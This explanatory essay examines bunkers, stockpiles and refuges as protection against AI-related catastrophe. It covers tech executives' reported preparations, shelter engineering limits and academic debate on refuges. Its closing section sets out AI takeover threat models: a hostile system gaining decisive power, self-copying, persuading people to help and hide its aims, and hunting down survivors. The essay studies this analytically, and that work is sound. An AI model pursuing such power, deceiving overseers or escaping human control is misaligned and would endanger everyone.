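# Bunkers and other physical preparations against AI catastrophe: what they could and could not protect against

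## Who is preparing, and what they say they fear

Physical preparations against AI catastrophe are the shelters, stockpiles and remote properties that people acquire in the hope of surviving a disaster caused or worsened by advanced AI. A shelter is a space that protects its occupants through a period of danger, and a bunker is a hardened shelter, usually underground. Some writers have also proposed refuges, which are designed to survive a global catastrophe and help civilisation recover. Most press coverage concerns a few very rich people in technology, some of whom lead or have led companies that build AI.

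Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some writers set the bar higher. Business Insider, for example, defines it as an AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and research. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Leading figures in the industry take such outcomes seriously, at least in public. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all endorsed a statement that advanced AI carries a risk of extinction and should be treated as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

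The people best known for their preparations have said little about superintelligence and a good deal about viruses, bombs and angry crowds. AI could do great harm without taking over. Someone could use an AI system to design a virus. A cyberattack could cut off power and, some days later, food. Mass unemployment could lead to riots, and rivalry over the technology could lead to a war between states. A concrete wall or a year's supply of rice would help with only some of these dangers. One plausible view is that a bunker is useless against a superintelligence but may help against the disorder around it.

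### Sam Altman

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, talked about his own preparations in 2016, 2023 and 2025. The fullest account is the earliest, from a New Yorker profile that SFist (2016) quoted at length. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in young start-ups, and was already helping to run OpenAI, then a small non-profit. After listing racing cars and flying rented planes as hobbies, he said he also had an odd one, preparing for survival. He explained that his friends liked to talk about the end of the world when they were drunk.

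Altman put a man-made virus first on his list of dangers. Five years earlier, a Dutch laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to make it highly contagious. Altman said that since then, the chance of someone releasing a lethal synthetic virus within twenty years had become "nonzero". The other popular scenarios were "A.I. that attacks us" and nations fighting with nuclear weapons over scarce resources. To prepare, he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli army gas masks and a large piece of land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. If a pandemic came, his backup plan was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

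The supplies suit the virus and the war much better than an AI attack. Potassium iodide is for a nuclear emergency, because it keeps the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine. Guns and gold are for when the police and the banks have stopped working. Nothing on the list protects specifically against an AI that attacks people, and Altman did not suggest that it would.

In October 2023, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on stage whether AI worried him enough to have a bunker. He said no, explaining that he had "structures", which he did not describe, but would not call them a bunker. "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong," he added, and called the question ridiculous, Business Insider reported.

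People quote that sentence as an expert verdict on bunkers, but it is weak support for one. Altman gave no reasons, he was half-joking, and "goes wrong" can cover almost anything. If he meant a catastrophe that kills everyone, then by definition no shelter helps. The claim is far from obvious if he meant a badly managed arrival of AGI, with blackouts and fighting but many survivors, and it would then fit poorly with his own stock of water and batteries. The remark does show that Altman, who had once listed an attacking AI among the reasons people give for preparing, did not present his preparations as an answer to it.

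The third account is from July 2025, when Altman spent an hour and a half on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, *This Past Weekend*. Most of the conversation was about the race between AI companies and what automation would do to work and to people's sense of purpose, according to *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025). When Von asked about bunkers, Altman said he had underground concrete basements with heavy reinforcement, but again nothing he would call a bunker. Most people would call such a basement a bunker or something very close to one. Although the interview was largely about AI, the danger he gave was war, with people "dropping bombs again", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid 'people dropping bombs again'*.

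Retellings have made Altman's basements sound more sinister than he did. Ynetnews' *Silicon Valley billionaires prepare for doomsday with secret bunkers and luxury compounds* refers to his "hidden underground shelter", even though he had already discussed it on a very popular podcast.

### Ilya Sutskever

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, is the only one of these figures whose reported plan for a bunker was explicitly about AGI. The journalist Karen Hao reported it in her book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with about 90 current and former OpenAI employees. The Atlantic published an extract in May 2025, and Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces the passage about the bunker.

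In the summer of 2023, Sutskever was speaking to a group of new researchers and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied, adding that getting into it would of course be optional. Hao's account relies on the memory of an unnamed researcher who was present, but two other people told her that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker. A misheard joke is therefore unlikely, though it is unclear how literally he meant it.

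In Hao's paraphrase, his reason was that governments all over the world would intensely desire such a powerful technology, and the core scientists who worked on it would need protection. This account assumes that AGI has arrived and its makers still have it. The threat comes from other people rather than the AI, presumably the agents or armed forces of states that want the technology for themselves or want to deny it to a rival. A guarded underground site is a fairly conventional answer to that problem, since governments have housed valuable scientists behind fences before.

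Retellings often leave out the reason for the shelter. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping*, from October 2025, says Sutskever wanted to dig a shelter for OpenAI's top scientists before the release of AGI, then immediately says that many of those who build advanced AI seem deeply afraid of what it could one day do. A reader would naturally conclude that the shelter was meant to protect against AGI itself. The article rightly notes that it is unclear who Sutskever meant by "we". Hao's account suggests he meant the core scientists, which would exclude most of the company's staff and everyone outside it.

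Sutskever may have had larger fears as well. The same researcher told Hao that a group of people, including Sutskever, believed that building AGI would bring about "a rapture", and meant the word literally. However, this is a colleague's interpretation of his beliefs, and the only motive Hao's account gives for the bunker is fear of governments. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, asked Sutskever and OpenAI for comment outside normal hours and got no reply. The bunker is known only from what people have said. No site, design or budget has come to light, and there is no evidence that construction began.

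### Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, by contrast, has a shelter but has not said what danger it is meant for. Work on his 1,400-acre estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai reportedly began as far back as 2014, according to the BBC, a year before OpenAI was founded. The estate includes an underground shelter with a blast-resistant door, an escape hatch and its own supplies of energy and food. Most of the detail comes from an investigation by the magazine Wired, as reported by Fortune (2024).

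In 2024, Zuckerberg denied that the space, which covers about 5,000 square feet, was a doomsday bunker. He called it "just like a little shelter, it's like a basement". That description is hard to reconcile with its blast-resistant door, which few basements need. But neither the door nor the food store suggests that he fears AI in particular, since both would be equally useful against a hurricane, a kidnapper or a missile.

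Secrecy has done much to encourage the rumours. Almost everyone who worked on the site, including painters, had to sign a strict non-disclosure agreement. Zuckerberg's team hired separate crews for separate projects and forbade them to speak to one another. Some workers told Wired anonymously that they imagined a post-apocalyptic bunker or even "a vast underground city". Their guesses deserve little weight, because separating the crews must have kept most workers from seeing more than their own part of the site.

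The sums in the headlines also mislead. *Mark Zuckerberg's reported $100 million compound in Hawaii* (Morris, 2024) puts the eventual cost above $270 million, despite the figure in its title, and Ynetnews puts it at $300 million. These figures cover the entire property, and how much was spent on the shelter is unknown. Its floor area is about 1/12,000 of the land area. In Palo Alto, where Zuckerberg has reportedly spent $110 million on 11 properties, he has apparently added another 7,000 square feet of underground space. The building permits refer to basements, but the BBC notes that some neighbours call the space a bunker.

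According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Thiel obtained New Zealand citizenship, bought land there and planned a complex of buildings on it, but the local authorities refused permission because it would harm the landscape. Altman's 2016 plan for a pandemic relied on a house that Thiel already had there. A pandemic is the danger most firmly linked to Thiel's New Zealand property, but Altman's plan is little evidence of what Thiel himself had in mind.

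Thiel was refused permission despite his great wealth. A person who wants a remote refuge has to build it years ahead, in peacetime, under ordinary planning law and among neighbours who may not want it.

### Reid Hoffman and the survivalists of 2017

The most quoted number on this subject dates from January 2017, when the New Yorker published an article by Evan Osnos about survivalism among the very rich. Osnos asked Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, how common it was. Hoffman estimated that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some level of "apocalypse insurance", such as an underground bunker, as Domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017) reported. He also said that buying a house in New Zealand was a kind of "wink, wink, say no more".

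Hoffman is well connected, but his estimate was an impression of his acquaintances, and he had not surveyed anyone. People can also want a house in New Zealand for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The BBC gives the figure as about half of "the super-wealthy", a far larger group than the Silicon Valley billionaires Hoffman was describing.

Hoffman said some rich people feared a backlash against Silicon Valley as artificial intelligence advanced. Osnos heard the same from others and explained the fear in a Fresh Air radio interview, *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*. Driverless cars and trucks would take people's jobs, and the people who lost them might turn on those responsible for the technology. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal who disliked the survivalist talk around him, summed up the worry as "the pitchforks". AI was among the fears in 2017,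 but as a cause of unemployment and unrest.

The other fears on Osnos's list were more traditional: a pandemic on the scale that Ebola had threatened, an earthquake on the San Andreas fault, a hack that brought down the electric grid. Political fears were also prominent. Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, worried about a temporary collapse of government. He had guns, ammunition, food and a couple of motorcycles for leaving town quickly, and he had eye surgery so that he would not depend on a supply of contact lenses. Antonio García Martínez, formerly of Facebook, bought five acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest during the 2016 presidential campaign and equipped them with generators, solar panels and thousands of rounds of ammunition. He feared that American society was losing the shared belief that held it together.

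Osnos observed that these people thought less about what the first event might be than about its aftermath. Someone who plans this way can store food and water for a time when the shops are empty without deciding whether the cause will be a virus, a hacker or an election. The owners of many properties now described as AI bunkers may therefore not have had any single danger in mind.

A purchase also doesn't show how likely the buyer thinks a catastrophe is. Justin Kan, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, told Osnos about a call from a friend at a hedge fund after Donald Trump's election. The friend argued that if Trump turned out to be a fascist dictator, the expected value of a home overseas would be very high. The friend was treating the home as insurance. A second home costs a billionaire very little compared with what it might save, so buying one makes sense even if the probability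 of catastrophe is one in a hundred or less.

### How many people are preparing for AI

Since ChatGPT's release, the press has begun attributing older preparations to fear of AI. Harrison Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* treats Altman's 2016 supplies as preparation for AI, although Altman had put the virus first. In November 2026, the German magazine Der Spiegel covered the fears of AI's leaders, again citing Zuckerberg's shelter and Altman's guns, gold and medicines, although the Altman example was by then ten years old. Someone who bought land in 2016 for fear of bird flu may be glad of it in 2026 for fear of AI, but the purchase is not evidence of the later fear. Repeating a few old cases also makes it look as if more people are preparing.

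Nobody appears to have counted the shelters that people have bought or built because of AI. A count would be difficult because owners value secrecy and large houses serve many purposes. A Business Insider article on billionaire bunkers mentioned Jeff Bezos's two mansions on Indian Creek, a guarded island in Miami, but conceded that the purchases might have no connection with doomsday planning. Ynetnews lists Bezos's "fortified estates" without that caution. Nobody appears to have counted the people making cheaper preparations either. Some who worry about AI have built bioshelters at home, which are living spaces with filtered air at raised pressure to keep out airborne germs, and others have stopped saving for retirement.

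In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, Rushkoff describes five unnamed rich investors who asked him where to hide. Their worries included climate change and biological warfare. The Independent, which also spoke to Rushkoff, reports that buyers imagine different disasters, whether a pandemic worse than Covid, a nuclear war or an uprising against the wealthy.

The remaining figures come from bunker sellers, who gain from stories that the best-informed people in the world are quietly buying bunkers. Larry Hall, who converted a Cold War missile silo in Kansas into underground flats at about $3 million each, told Osnos that he had sold every unit except his own. *Sales of nuclear bunkers are soaring right now* (Mendoza 2024), an Associated Press report, described a booming trade in bunkers for nuclear war and included experts who doubted that they would work. The most specific number comes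 from Clyde Scott of Rising S, a maker of luxury bunkers, who told Business Insider in 2021 that the company had sold 232 high-end bunkers in about a decade, 200 of them in the previous five years. Even if accurate, that number is small, and all of those sales came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

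## What a shelter does, and the conditions under which it helps

Household shelters, such as those sold by Rising S, are meant to keep one family alive for days or months, until its members can come out into a world that still more or less works. The government bunker at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado is meant to keep commanders working through a nuclear war, while Switzerland has built shelter space for its entire population. A refuge has the most ambitious purpose, because the recovery of civilisation may depend on it.

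A shelter can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. If a war killed a tenth of a country's people, a family bunker might save the family inside it, although civilisation would have recovered without them. A refuge for a hundred people might prevent human extinction but do nothing for the other eight billion. Most of the academic writing is about refuges, so its conclusions apply only partly to a billionaire's private bunker.

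### Four kinds of protection

A shelter can provide a barrier, isolation, endurance and concealment. Each works against different dangers.

A barrier stops things that arrive from outside, such as blast, radiation, airborne germs and burglars. About 9 centimetres of packed earth halves the gamma radiation from fallout, so 90 centimetres cuts it roughly a thousandfold. Blast is harder to stop. Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015) repeats a newspaper's statement that Swiss homes must have a shelter able to withstand a 12-megaton explosion 700 metres away, unless the builder pays a fee. The figure is presumably a mistake for 12 kilotons, because the fireball of a 12-megaton bomb would be several kilometres across and the shelter would be inside it.

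Isolation from people who might bring the danger in is the main protection against infection, and it also keeps a shelter away from crowds and military targets. But isolation can come too late. People can carry a virus for days without symptoms, so those who run for shelter when the news breaks may take it in with them. The philosopher Karim Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, therefore wants refuges that always have people living in them, with at least a few weeks of quarantine for new arrivals. Travel can also stop without much warning. The blogger Vaniver, in *Biodefense Shelters*, recalls a friend who planned to go to New Zealand in a major crisis. By the time he looked for a flight during Covid, the government had shut down incoming flights. Altman's backup plan in 2016 had the same weakness, though a private jet and a host with citizenship might have helped.

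Endurance is the ability to live without deliveries. It matters when shops are empty, the grid is down or the air outside stays dangerous for a long time. An adult eating 2,500 kilocalories a day needs about 260 kilograms of dry food a year. Water takes up much more space. At three litres a day for drinking alone, a person needs over a tonne a year. A year's supply of food and drinking water for four people would fit into about 6 cubic metres. Ten years' supply would take about 57, more than the volume of a large living room. Anyone planning for a decade therefore needs a well or a way to recycle water, and probably a way to grow food.

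Concealment can protect a shelter from looters and soldiers, who cannot break into a place they don't know about, but not from fallout. A large shelter is hard to keep secret, though. The US government built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier resort in West Virginia, and it was useful only until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. Jebari wants the location of his refuge to be a state secret, but he also wants to fill it with about 150 randomly drafted citizens and replace them every year or so. After ten years, about 1,500 former residents would know a good deal about the place, as would the builders and suppliers.

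The technology executives' preparations are uneven by this measure. Zuckerberg's blast-resistant door is a barrier, Thiel's house in New Zealand offered isolation, and Altman's water and batteries provide endurance for a while. None of the three has much concealment left, because newspapers have printed the rough locations of all their properties.

### The limits of a sealed room

People foul the air in a closed shelter by breathing. Suppose four people shut themselves in an airtight room of 50 cubic metres (20 square metres of floor under a 2.5-metre ceiling). Each breathes out about 18 litres of carbon dioxide an hour, which is typical for someone sitting down. *Physiology or Psychology*, which measured the gases people give off, found an average of 19 litres, and the published range runs from 12.3 to 23.

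If *V* is the volume of the room, *n* the number of people and *q* each person's output, then the time *t* to reach a concentration *c* is

*t* = *cV* / (*nq*).

The room holds 50,000 litres of air, and the four people add 72 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. The gas reaches 1% of the air, or 500 litres, after about 7 hours, and 3%, or 1,500 litres, after about 21. The small amount already in fresh air barely changes these times. The table compares them with the effects and exposure limits from two American references: the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide* (2007), which reviews the evidence for submarine crews, and *Carbon dioxide* (1994), from the CDC, the national public health agency.

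| Carbon dioxide in the air | Time to reach it | Effect or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.5 hours | Recommended average limit over a working day |
| 1% | 7 hours | People at rest breathe about a third more air |
| 3% | 21 hours | Recommended limit for short exposures; headaches in some people |
| 4% | 28 hours | Immediately dangerous to life or health |
| 7% | 49 hours | Unconsciousness within minutes |

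The first day in the sealed room would be unpleasant but survivable. The National Research Council describes a trial in which seven people lived with 3% carbon dioxide for five days. Four had headaches on the first day, but these were gone by the third. However, the trial held carbon dioxide at 3%, while in the room it would keep rising. By the end of the second day the family would be close to passing out. Lack of oxygen would become dangerous later, because oxygen has fallen only from 21% to roughly 17.5% when carbon dioxide reaches 3%.

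About two litres of outside air per second, which a small fan or hand pump can supply, would keep the room at 1% carbon dioxide indefinitely. If the outside air carries germs or fallout, it has to pass through a filter first. If it is unusable, the occupants must absorb their carbon dioxide with chemicals and add oxygen from a store. That works for a few days, but over a year four people breathe out more than a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the usual absorbents would weigh more than the gas they capture. So nearly every shelter meant for longer stays depends on an air intake pipe to the surface, which someone could block.

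Heat also builds up in a shelter. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) sets "surface-independence", or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, as the gold standard for a refuge, and counts waste heat among the main obstacles to achieving it underground. To deal with the heat, it suggests pipes into the surrounding rock, running groundwater or a site inside a glacier.

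Growing food under lamps adds to a shelter's power demand and heat. A person eating 2,500 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of about 120 watts. If crops turned 2% of their lamps' electricity into food energy, which is optimistic, each person would need about 6 kilowatts of lighting day and night, almost all of which would end up as heat. For Jebari's 150 residents, that comes to roughly 900 kilowatts. That demand explains why he rules out diesel generators as the main source of power and wants a small nuclear reactor, citing a design that runs for 30 years without refuelling. Baum and colleagues prefer to make food by chemical synthesis, which uses less energy than growing plants, though they concede that the food may not taste as good.

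### What happened when people lived in closed habitats

Several groups have tried living in sealed habitats, mostly as practice for bases in space. The best known is Biosphere 2, a complex of airtight greenhouses in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993. Within about sixteen months the oxygen in its air fell from 21% to around 14.5%, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. Bare concrete absorbed the carbon dioxide the microbes gave off, which hid the cause for a while.

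The crew were also hungry, because the farm produced less than they wanted to eat. They split into two hostile groups. Jebari also mentions depression and failures of communication, and thinks the short rations and low oxygen probably hurt morale. This makes Biosphere 2 an ambiguous test of isolation, since eight well-fed people with plenty of oxygen might have got on better. But a shelter in a real catastrophe could easily run short of food and oxygen too, and its occupants would have much worse news from outside.

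Smaller habitats have controlled their air better. BIOS-3, a 315-cubic-metre Soviet installation in Krasnoyarsk, housed crews of up to three people, and one experiment lasted 180 days. Algae, wheat and vegetables renewed the air, but some of the food came from outside. Lunar Palace 1, at a university in Beijing, ran for 370 days, ending in May 2018, with two crews of four taking turns. It reportedly recycled about 98% of its materials.

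If Lunar Palace's figure held for thirty years, the missing 2% would add up to only about seven months of supplies, which a shelter could store. Pumps, lamps and circuit boards are a bigger worry, because the occupants couldn't grow replacements. All three habitats had electricity from outside, engineers within reach and a door that could be opened. The longest uninterrupted stay lasted two years and needed extra oxygen, whereas Jebari wants provisions for at least a few decades.

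*Long Term Shelters to Avoid Humanity Extinction* (Salotti, 2023) examines what people would need to survive a giant comet impact in a shelter, but the same needs apply to any long stay. A shelter that relies on stored supplies might last two or three years, after which its occupants would need breathable air and farmland outside. To stay inside longer, they would have to make and repair everything themselves, which may take more people than the shelter holds.

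Salotti's test adds up the hours of work each person needs every year for air and food, energy, industry, building and social life. Larger groups save time because they share. Two hammers may serve ten people, so each person spends a fifth as long making hammers as someone living alone. Salotti captures this with a "sharing factor" *s*, equal to the time a task takes per head for one person divided by the time it takes per head in the group. If *r* is the yearly time that one person alone would need for a task, the group can survive only if

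the sum of *r*/*s* over all tasks < 2,740 hours per person per year.

Passing this test leaves no margin for accidents, so Salotti borrows a rule from aviation and wants three of every essential system and three times the working hours required. The essential work then has to fit into about 913 hours. Meeting the rule might take a huge underground city, in one example for a million people, and Salotti doubts that anyone could specify the machinery in advance. Even a well-equipped shelter might fail through a slow decline that nobody inside could stop.

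The test counts working hours but gives little indication of whether the occupants will want to work. In one submarine study that the National Research Council reviewed, 23 crewmen spent 42 days in air with 1.5% carbon dioxide. Their scores on coordination tests held up, but they became more anxious, apathetic, uncooperative and eager to leave, even though they were sailors under orders on a trip with a known end. To counter low morale, Jebari sensibly suggests gardens, exercise, useful work, plenty of room and places for whole families. He is less sure who should control the door. He considers a temporary lock that closes at a sign of catastrophe, such as a crash in global share prices, or a majority vote to open the door, but admits that too little is known about how people would behave.

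There may also be few people willing to live in a shelter. At a weekend meeting on shelters in 2022, Vaniver asked roughly 25 people with a professional or at least serious interest in the subject whether they would live in one or move their family into one. Nobody raised a hand. If a shelter stands empty, nobody is there to notice a leaking pipe or a dead battery. Vaniver says the usual answer is to give the space an everyday use, such as an underground swimming pool.

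### When a refuge would make a difference

Even a refuge that works as designed would matter only in some catastrophes. Beckstead, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out three conditions: a global catastrophe occurs, the people in the refuge survive it, and they have advantages that let them help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone. The special case for building a refuge depends on all three.

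The third condition is the hardest to meet, and it applies only to refuges. A family buys a shelter to survive a disaster that might otherwise kill them, and they don't need to be indispensable afterwards. So Beckstead's scepticism doesn't show that household shelters are a waste of money.

He left aside how likely each catastrophe was and sorted the proposed ones by what a refuge could add.

| Class of catastrophe | Examples | What a refuge could add |
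|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Alien invasion, runaway AI, self-replicating nanomachines | Little or nothing, because the people inside would die too |
| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Very little, because enough people and resources survive elsewhere |
| Very long-term environmental damage | Climate change, supernovae | Little, because the damage outlasts the stay |
| Intense destruction | Engineered pandemic, cobalt bomb | A great deal, if everyone outside dies |
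| Global food crisis | Supervolcano, asteroid, nuclear winter | A hidden store that hungry outsiders cannot divide up |
| Social collapse | Extreme pandemic or world war | Skilled people, food and tools in one place |

A refuge would be most valuable in cases of intense destruction, but Beckstead found very few of them. Nuclear war does not qualify. He cites a 1979 US government estimate that an all-out exchange would kill between 35% and 77% of Americans within 30 days, which would still leave tens of millions alive. The two candidates he took seriously were a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon with a casing that turns into radioactive cobalt-60. The isotope's radioactivity halves every 5.26 years, so it takes about half a century to fall to a thousandth of its initial level. Jebari says that any nuclear-armed state could build such a bomb. Beckstead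 replies that nobody is publicly known to have built one, and that spreading the cobalt evenly enough to kill everybody looks very difficult. People in refuges would also need decades of food, while existing shelters generally hold a year's worth at most.

In a food crisis, a refuge's stores would be tiny compared with the world's grain silos, livestock and fisheries. They could still matter if there was enough food for some people but not for all, and fighting or equal sharing left everyone else with too little. A secret refuge would keep its food. An armed gang that seized a grain elevator might do the same, as Beckstead points out, and so might an isolated community of survivalists.

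After a social collapse, most houses, farms and mines would remain and plenty of farmers and hunters would be alive, but the survivors might lack organisation. Beckstead thinks the special appeal of a refuge may be that its people would already know each other and have food, tools and skills in the same place. This is reasonable, although the crew of Biosphere 2 also knew each other and still split into factions.

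Partial refuges already exist. According to figures Beckstead collected in 2014, Switzerland had 300,000 communal shelters, with a million more spaces than its 7.6 million people needed and food for four and a half months. American nuclear submarines carried crews of over 100 and could stay underwater for more than 90 days. Private firms had sold shelter space to thousands of people. There were also more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples, who know how to live without industry. Their vulnerability to common diseases shows how little contact they have with outsiders.

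Each of these has weaknesses as a refuge. People may not reach a government bunker in the half hour or less before a missile lands. Mount Weather, an American bunker for officials, was originally all-male, and submarine crews were mostly or entirely male too, which matters if the aim is to repopulate the world. Isolated peoples would be very hard to wipe out but might never rebuild an industrial society, or want to. Still, a new refuge would add to those that already exist. Vaniver compares it with another type of Covid vaccine, since one vaccine does a great deal of good but having four is not four times as good.

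### The case for building them anyway

Supporters of refuges argue that human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, so even a small reduction in the risk could be worth a lot of money. Jason Matheny made this case in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), in a passage that Beckstead quotes. He observed that leaders had bunkers and crops had seed vaults, but he knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge for humanity in general. He wrote that a hundred people might be enough to repopulate the Earth. This would take thousands of years, which he called a small setback compared with extinction.

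In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson took 100 survivors living close together as the minimum for humanity to continue, because about 70 people seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and of the Americas. He imagined secret, well-stocked rooms deep in a mine, with some way to watch the surface and block the entrance. A hundred people cannot run an industrial economy and perhaps not even a farming one, so Hanson suggested filling the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. He estimated that humanity could return to its present numbers and wealth within 20,000 years.

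His argument has a mathematical core. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event worse than some severity *s* seems to follow a power law:

*P*(*S* > *s*) = *ks*<sup>−*α*</sup>.

Here *k* is a constant, and *α* measures how quickly large events become rarer. For deaths in war, Hanson gives *α* as 0.41. A war that kills at least ten times as many people is only about 2.6 times less likely, so most of the expected deaths come from the very largest wars. No data cover events that kill most of humanity, so he considered two guesses about how the curve continues there.

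In one case, people hardly differ in their ability to survive. A disaster would then either leave a large population or kill everyone, and would be very unlikely to leave only a few dozen survivors. Hanson's illustrative numbers for this case give a roughly one in a thousand chance each year of an event that destroys humanity. He thought there was little point in preparing specially for extinction here, because a disaster would almost never leave humanity near the borderline between survival and extinction.

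The other possibility is that people differ a great deal, because some are remote, rich, healthy or well armed. Some would then survive even a terrible disaster, so killing everyone would take a far stronger event. The yearly chance of ending up with fewer than 100 people falls to one in 500,000. Refuges can help in this case. Halving the number of survivors humanity needs, for instance with stored genetic material, would help as much as cutting the rate of such disasters by about 25%.

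These figures give only limited support for refuges. Refuges help most when people vary widely in their ability to survive, but in that case extinction was already very unlikely. A perfect refuge could reduce the yearly risk by at most one in 500,000. Hanson described the analysis as very crude. He included earthquakes among the disasters with a dangerous tail, but Beckstead objects that rock can take only so much strain before it breaks, so the largest possible earthquake is not much stronger than the one in Chile in 1960, which was nowhere near a global catastrophe. Beckstead also doubts the plan to recruit hunter-gatherers, because many of them would probably survive outside a refuge.

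Jebari's argument, which does not use probabilities, concerns "black swan" extinction events, or dangers that nobody has foreseen. Engineers deal with unforeseen failures by adding independent safety barriers, each sufficient by itself, such as lifeboats on a ship or a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor without an operator. A sealed and permanently occupied refuge would be such a barrier for humanity. It would cost billions of dollars, but far less than a colony on the Moon.

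Beckstead answers that nearly all the known catastrophes are overkill, underkill or a crisis of food or social order, and that unknown ones would probably be similar. This is a sensible default, but it gives little reason for confidence about dangers nobody has examined. Jebari has the stronger argument in principle, but his refuge faces practical problems. It needs a reactor, a farm, a secret location and a steady supply of draftees, and experience with the closed habitats suggests that at least one of these would go wrong.

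By 2022 the idea had possible funders. Zhang and Karpur (2022), in *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, looked for people to plan and lead such a project on behalf of a small working group. Their refuge would shelter a nucleus of people and materials for rebuilding, preserve cosmopolitan values after a collapse, and provide a safe laboratory where scientists could develop vaccines and treatments during a pandemic. The laboratory improves on the older proposals because it could help people outside the refuge during the catastrophe, and would be useful even if millions of others survived.

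### Dangers that search for their victims

Zhang and Karpur claimed only that refuges could reduce existential risk from a wide range of "non-agentic sources", meaning dangers that have no goals of their own, such as a volcano, a cloud of fallout or a virus. That excludes an invading army or an AI system that acts against people. Beckstead similarly grouped alien invasion and runaway AI as very powerful hostile forces that would have little trouble destroying any survivors.

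A shelter is a fixed defence, so it matters whether the threat can adapt. Gamma rays do not get stronger when someone adds more earth, so an engineer can calculate the thickness needed. An adaptive adversary looks for its victims and changes its methods when they defend themselves. If the door is too strong, it can try the air intake, and by the sealed-room calculation the people inside then have about a day before they must act. If they have scrubbers and oxygen, it can wait until their stores run out. Concealment is useless against fallout, but against an adaptive adversary it is the most important of the four protections, because the others may only delay the adversary once it has found the shelter.

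Vaniver argues that shelters work against disease because infections need physical proximity to spread, so walls and distance are enough to protect people who have not been exposed. With AGI, however, "the adversary is thinking against you". A virus can mutate, but it cannot learn that a family has sealed its windows and then look for another way in.

Many real dangers fall between a volcano and a superintelligence in their ability to search for a shelter and adapt to its defences. Hungry neighbours can do both, but they are few, tired and no cleverer than the people inside. A virus does not search, although the person who releases it might. Beckstead imagines someone who wants to kill everybody and sprays a pathogen from aircraft over isolated peoples. Wars increasingly involve machines that can look for targets by themselves. One commenter on *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*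 wondered how often a bunker would have to be hidden to be useful, for instance in a world war with automated weapons that sought out bunkers. The same person argued that a refuge near other people should cooperate with them. Cooperation is probably the cheapest defence against neighbours, but it would not stop such weapons.

Hanson's hopeful curve depends on some people being much harder to kill than others, because they live further away or have larger stores. Those differences persist in a famine or an epidemic, since neither involves a search for survivors. A capable adversary that kept searching would gradually reduce them, and the world would move towards his other curve, in which almost no disaster stops just short of killing everyone.

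## Why a hostile superintelligence would defeat a shelter

Altman's remark that nothing would help "if AGI goes wrong" and Beckstead's overkill class both take for granted an argument with five steps.

1. The system has gained decisive power over the world outside the shelter.
2. It wants the occupants dead, or it wants resources whose use would kill them.
3. It can find them.
4. It can break in, cut them off, outwait them or make the planet unlivable.
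5. So a shelter at most delays their death.

"Wants" implies nothing about feelings here. It means only that the system reliably acts to bring something about.

Premise 3 matters only if the AI searches for survivors. A family that nobody finds can still starve, or leave the shelter to find the planet too hot to live on. Someone who doubts that an AI would bother to search for people in bunkers therefore still has to answer half of the argument.

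The phrase "hostile superintelligence" makes the conclusion look easier to reach than it is. "Hostile" implies premise 2, but "superintelligence" doesn't imply premise 1, although many people assume it does.

### Power as well as intelligence

A superintelligence running in a single data centre, whose operators could still cut the power, might work out the best way to dig a family out of a mountain but would have no equipment to do it. For decisive power, it would need mines, factories, vehicles and power stations, or people willing to run them for it, and it would have to keep control of them against the wishes of nearly everyone else. In 2026, AI systems still depend on people to build, supply and repair almost everything they run on.

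Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even in complete agreement. A prepotent system need not be a superintelligence. The paper compares it to a virus, which can destroy a far more intelligent animal just by getting past its immune system. A prepotent system might do science and engineering better than all the top human experts together, copy itself and use up resources too fast for anyone to intervene, or persuade nations to hand over control. A superintelligence that never gained control of anything would not be prepotent, and people would not need a bunker to protect them from it.

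Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, reached a similar list, though he is sceptical of the threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that his team tried to describe how an AI could kill every human being and found it very hard, though not impossible. The AI would have to make extinction its objective, control the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep going without human support once society began to collapse. The first requirement belongs to premise 2 and the other three to premise 1.

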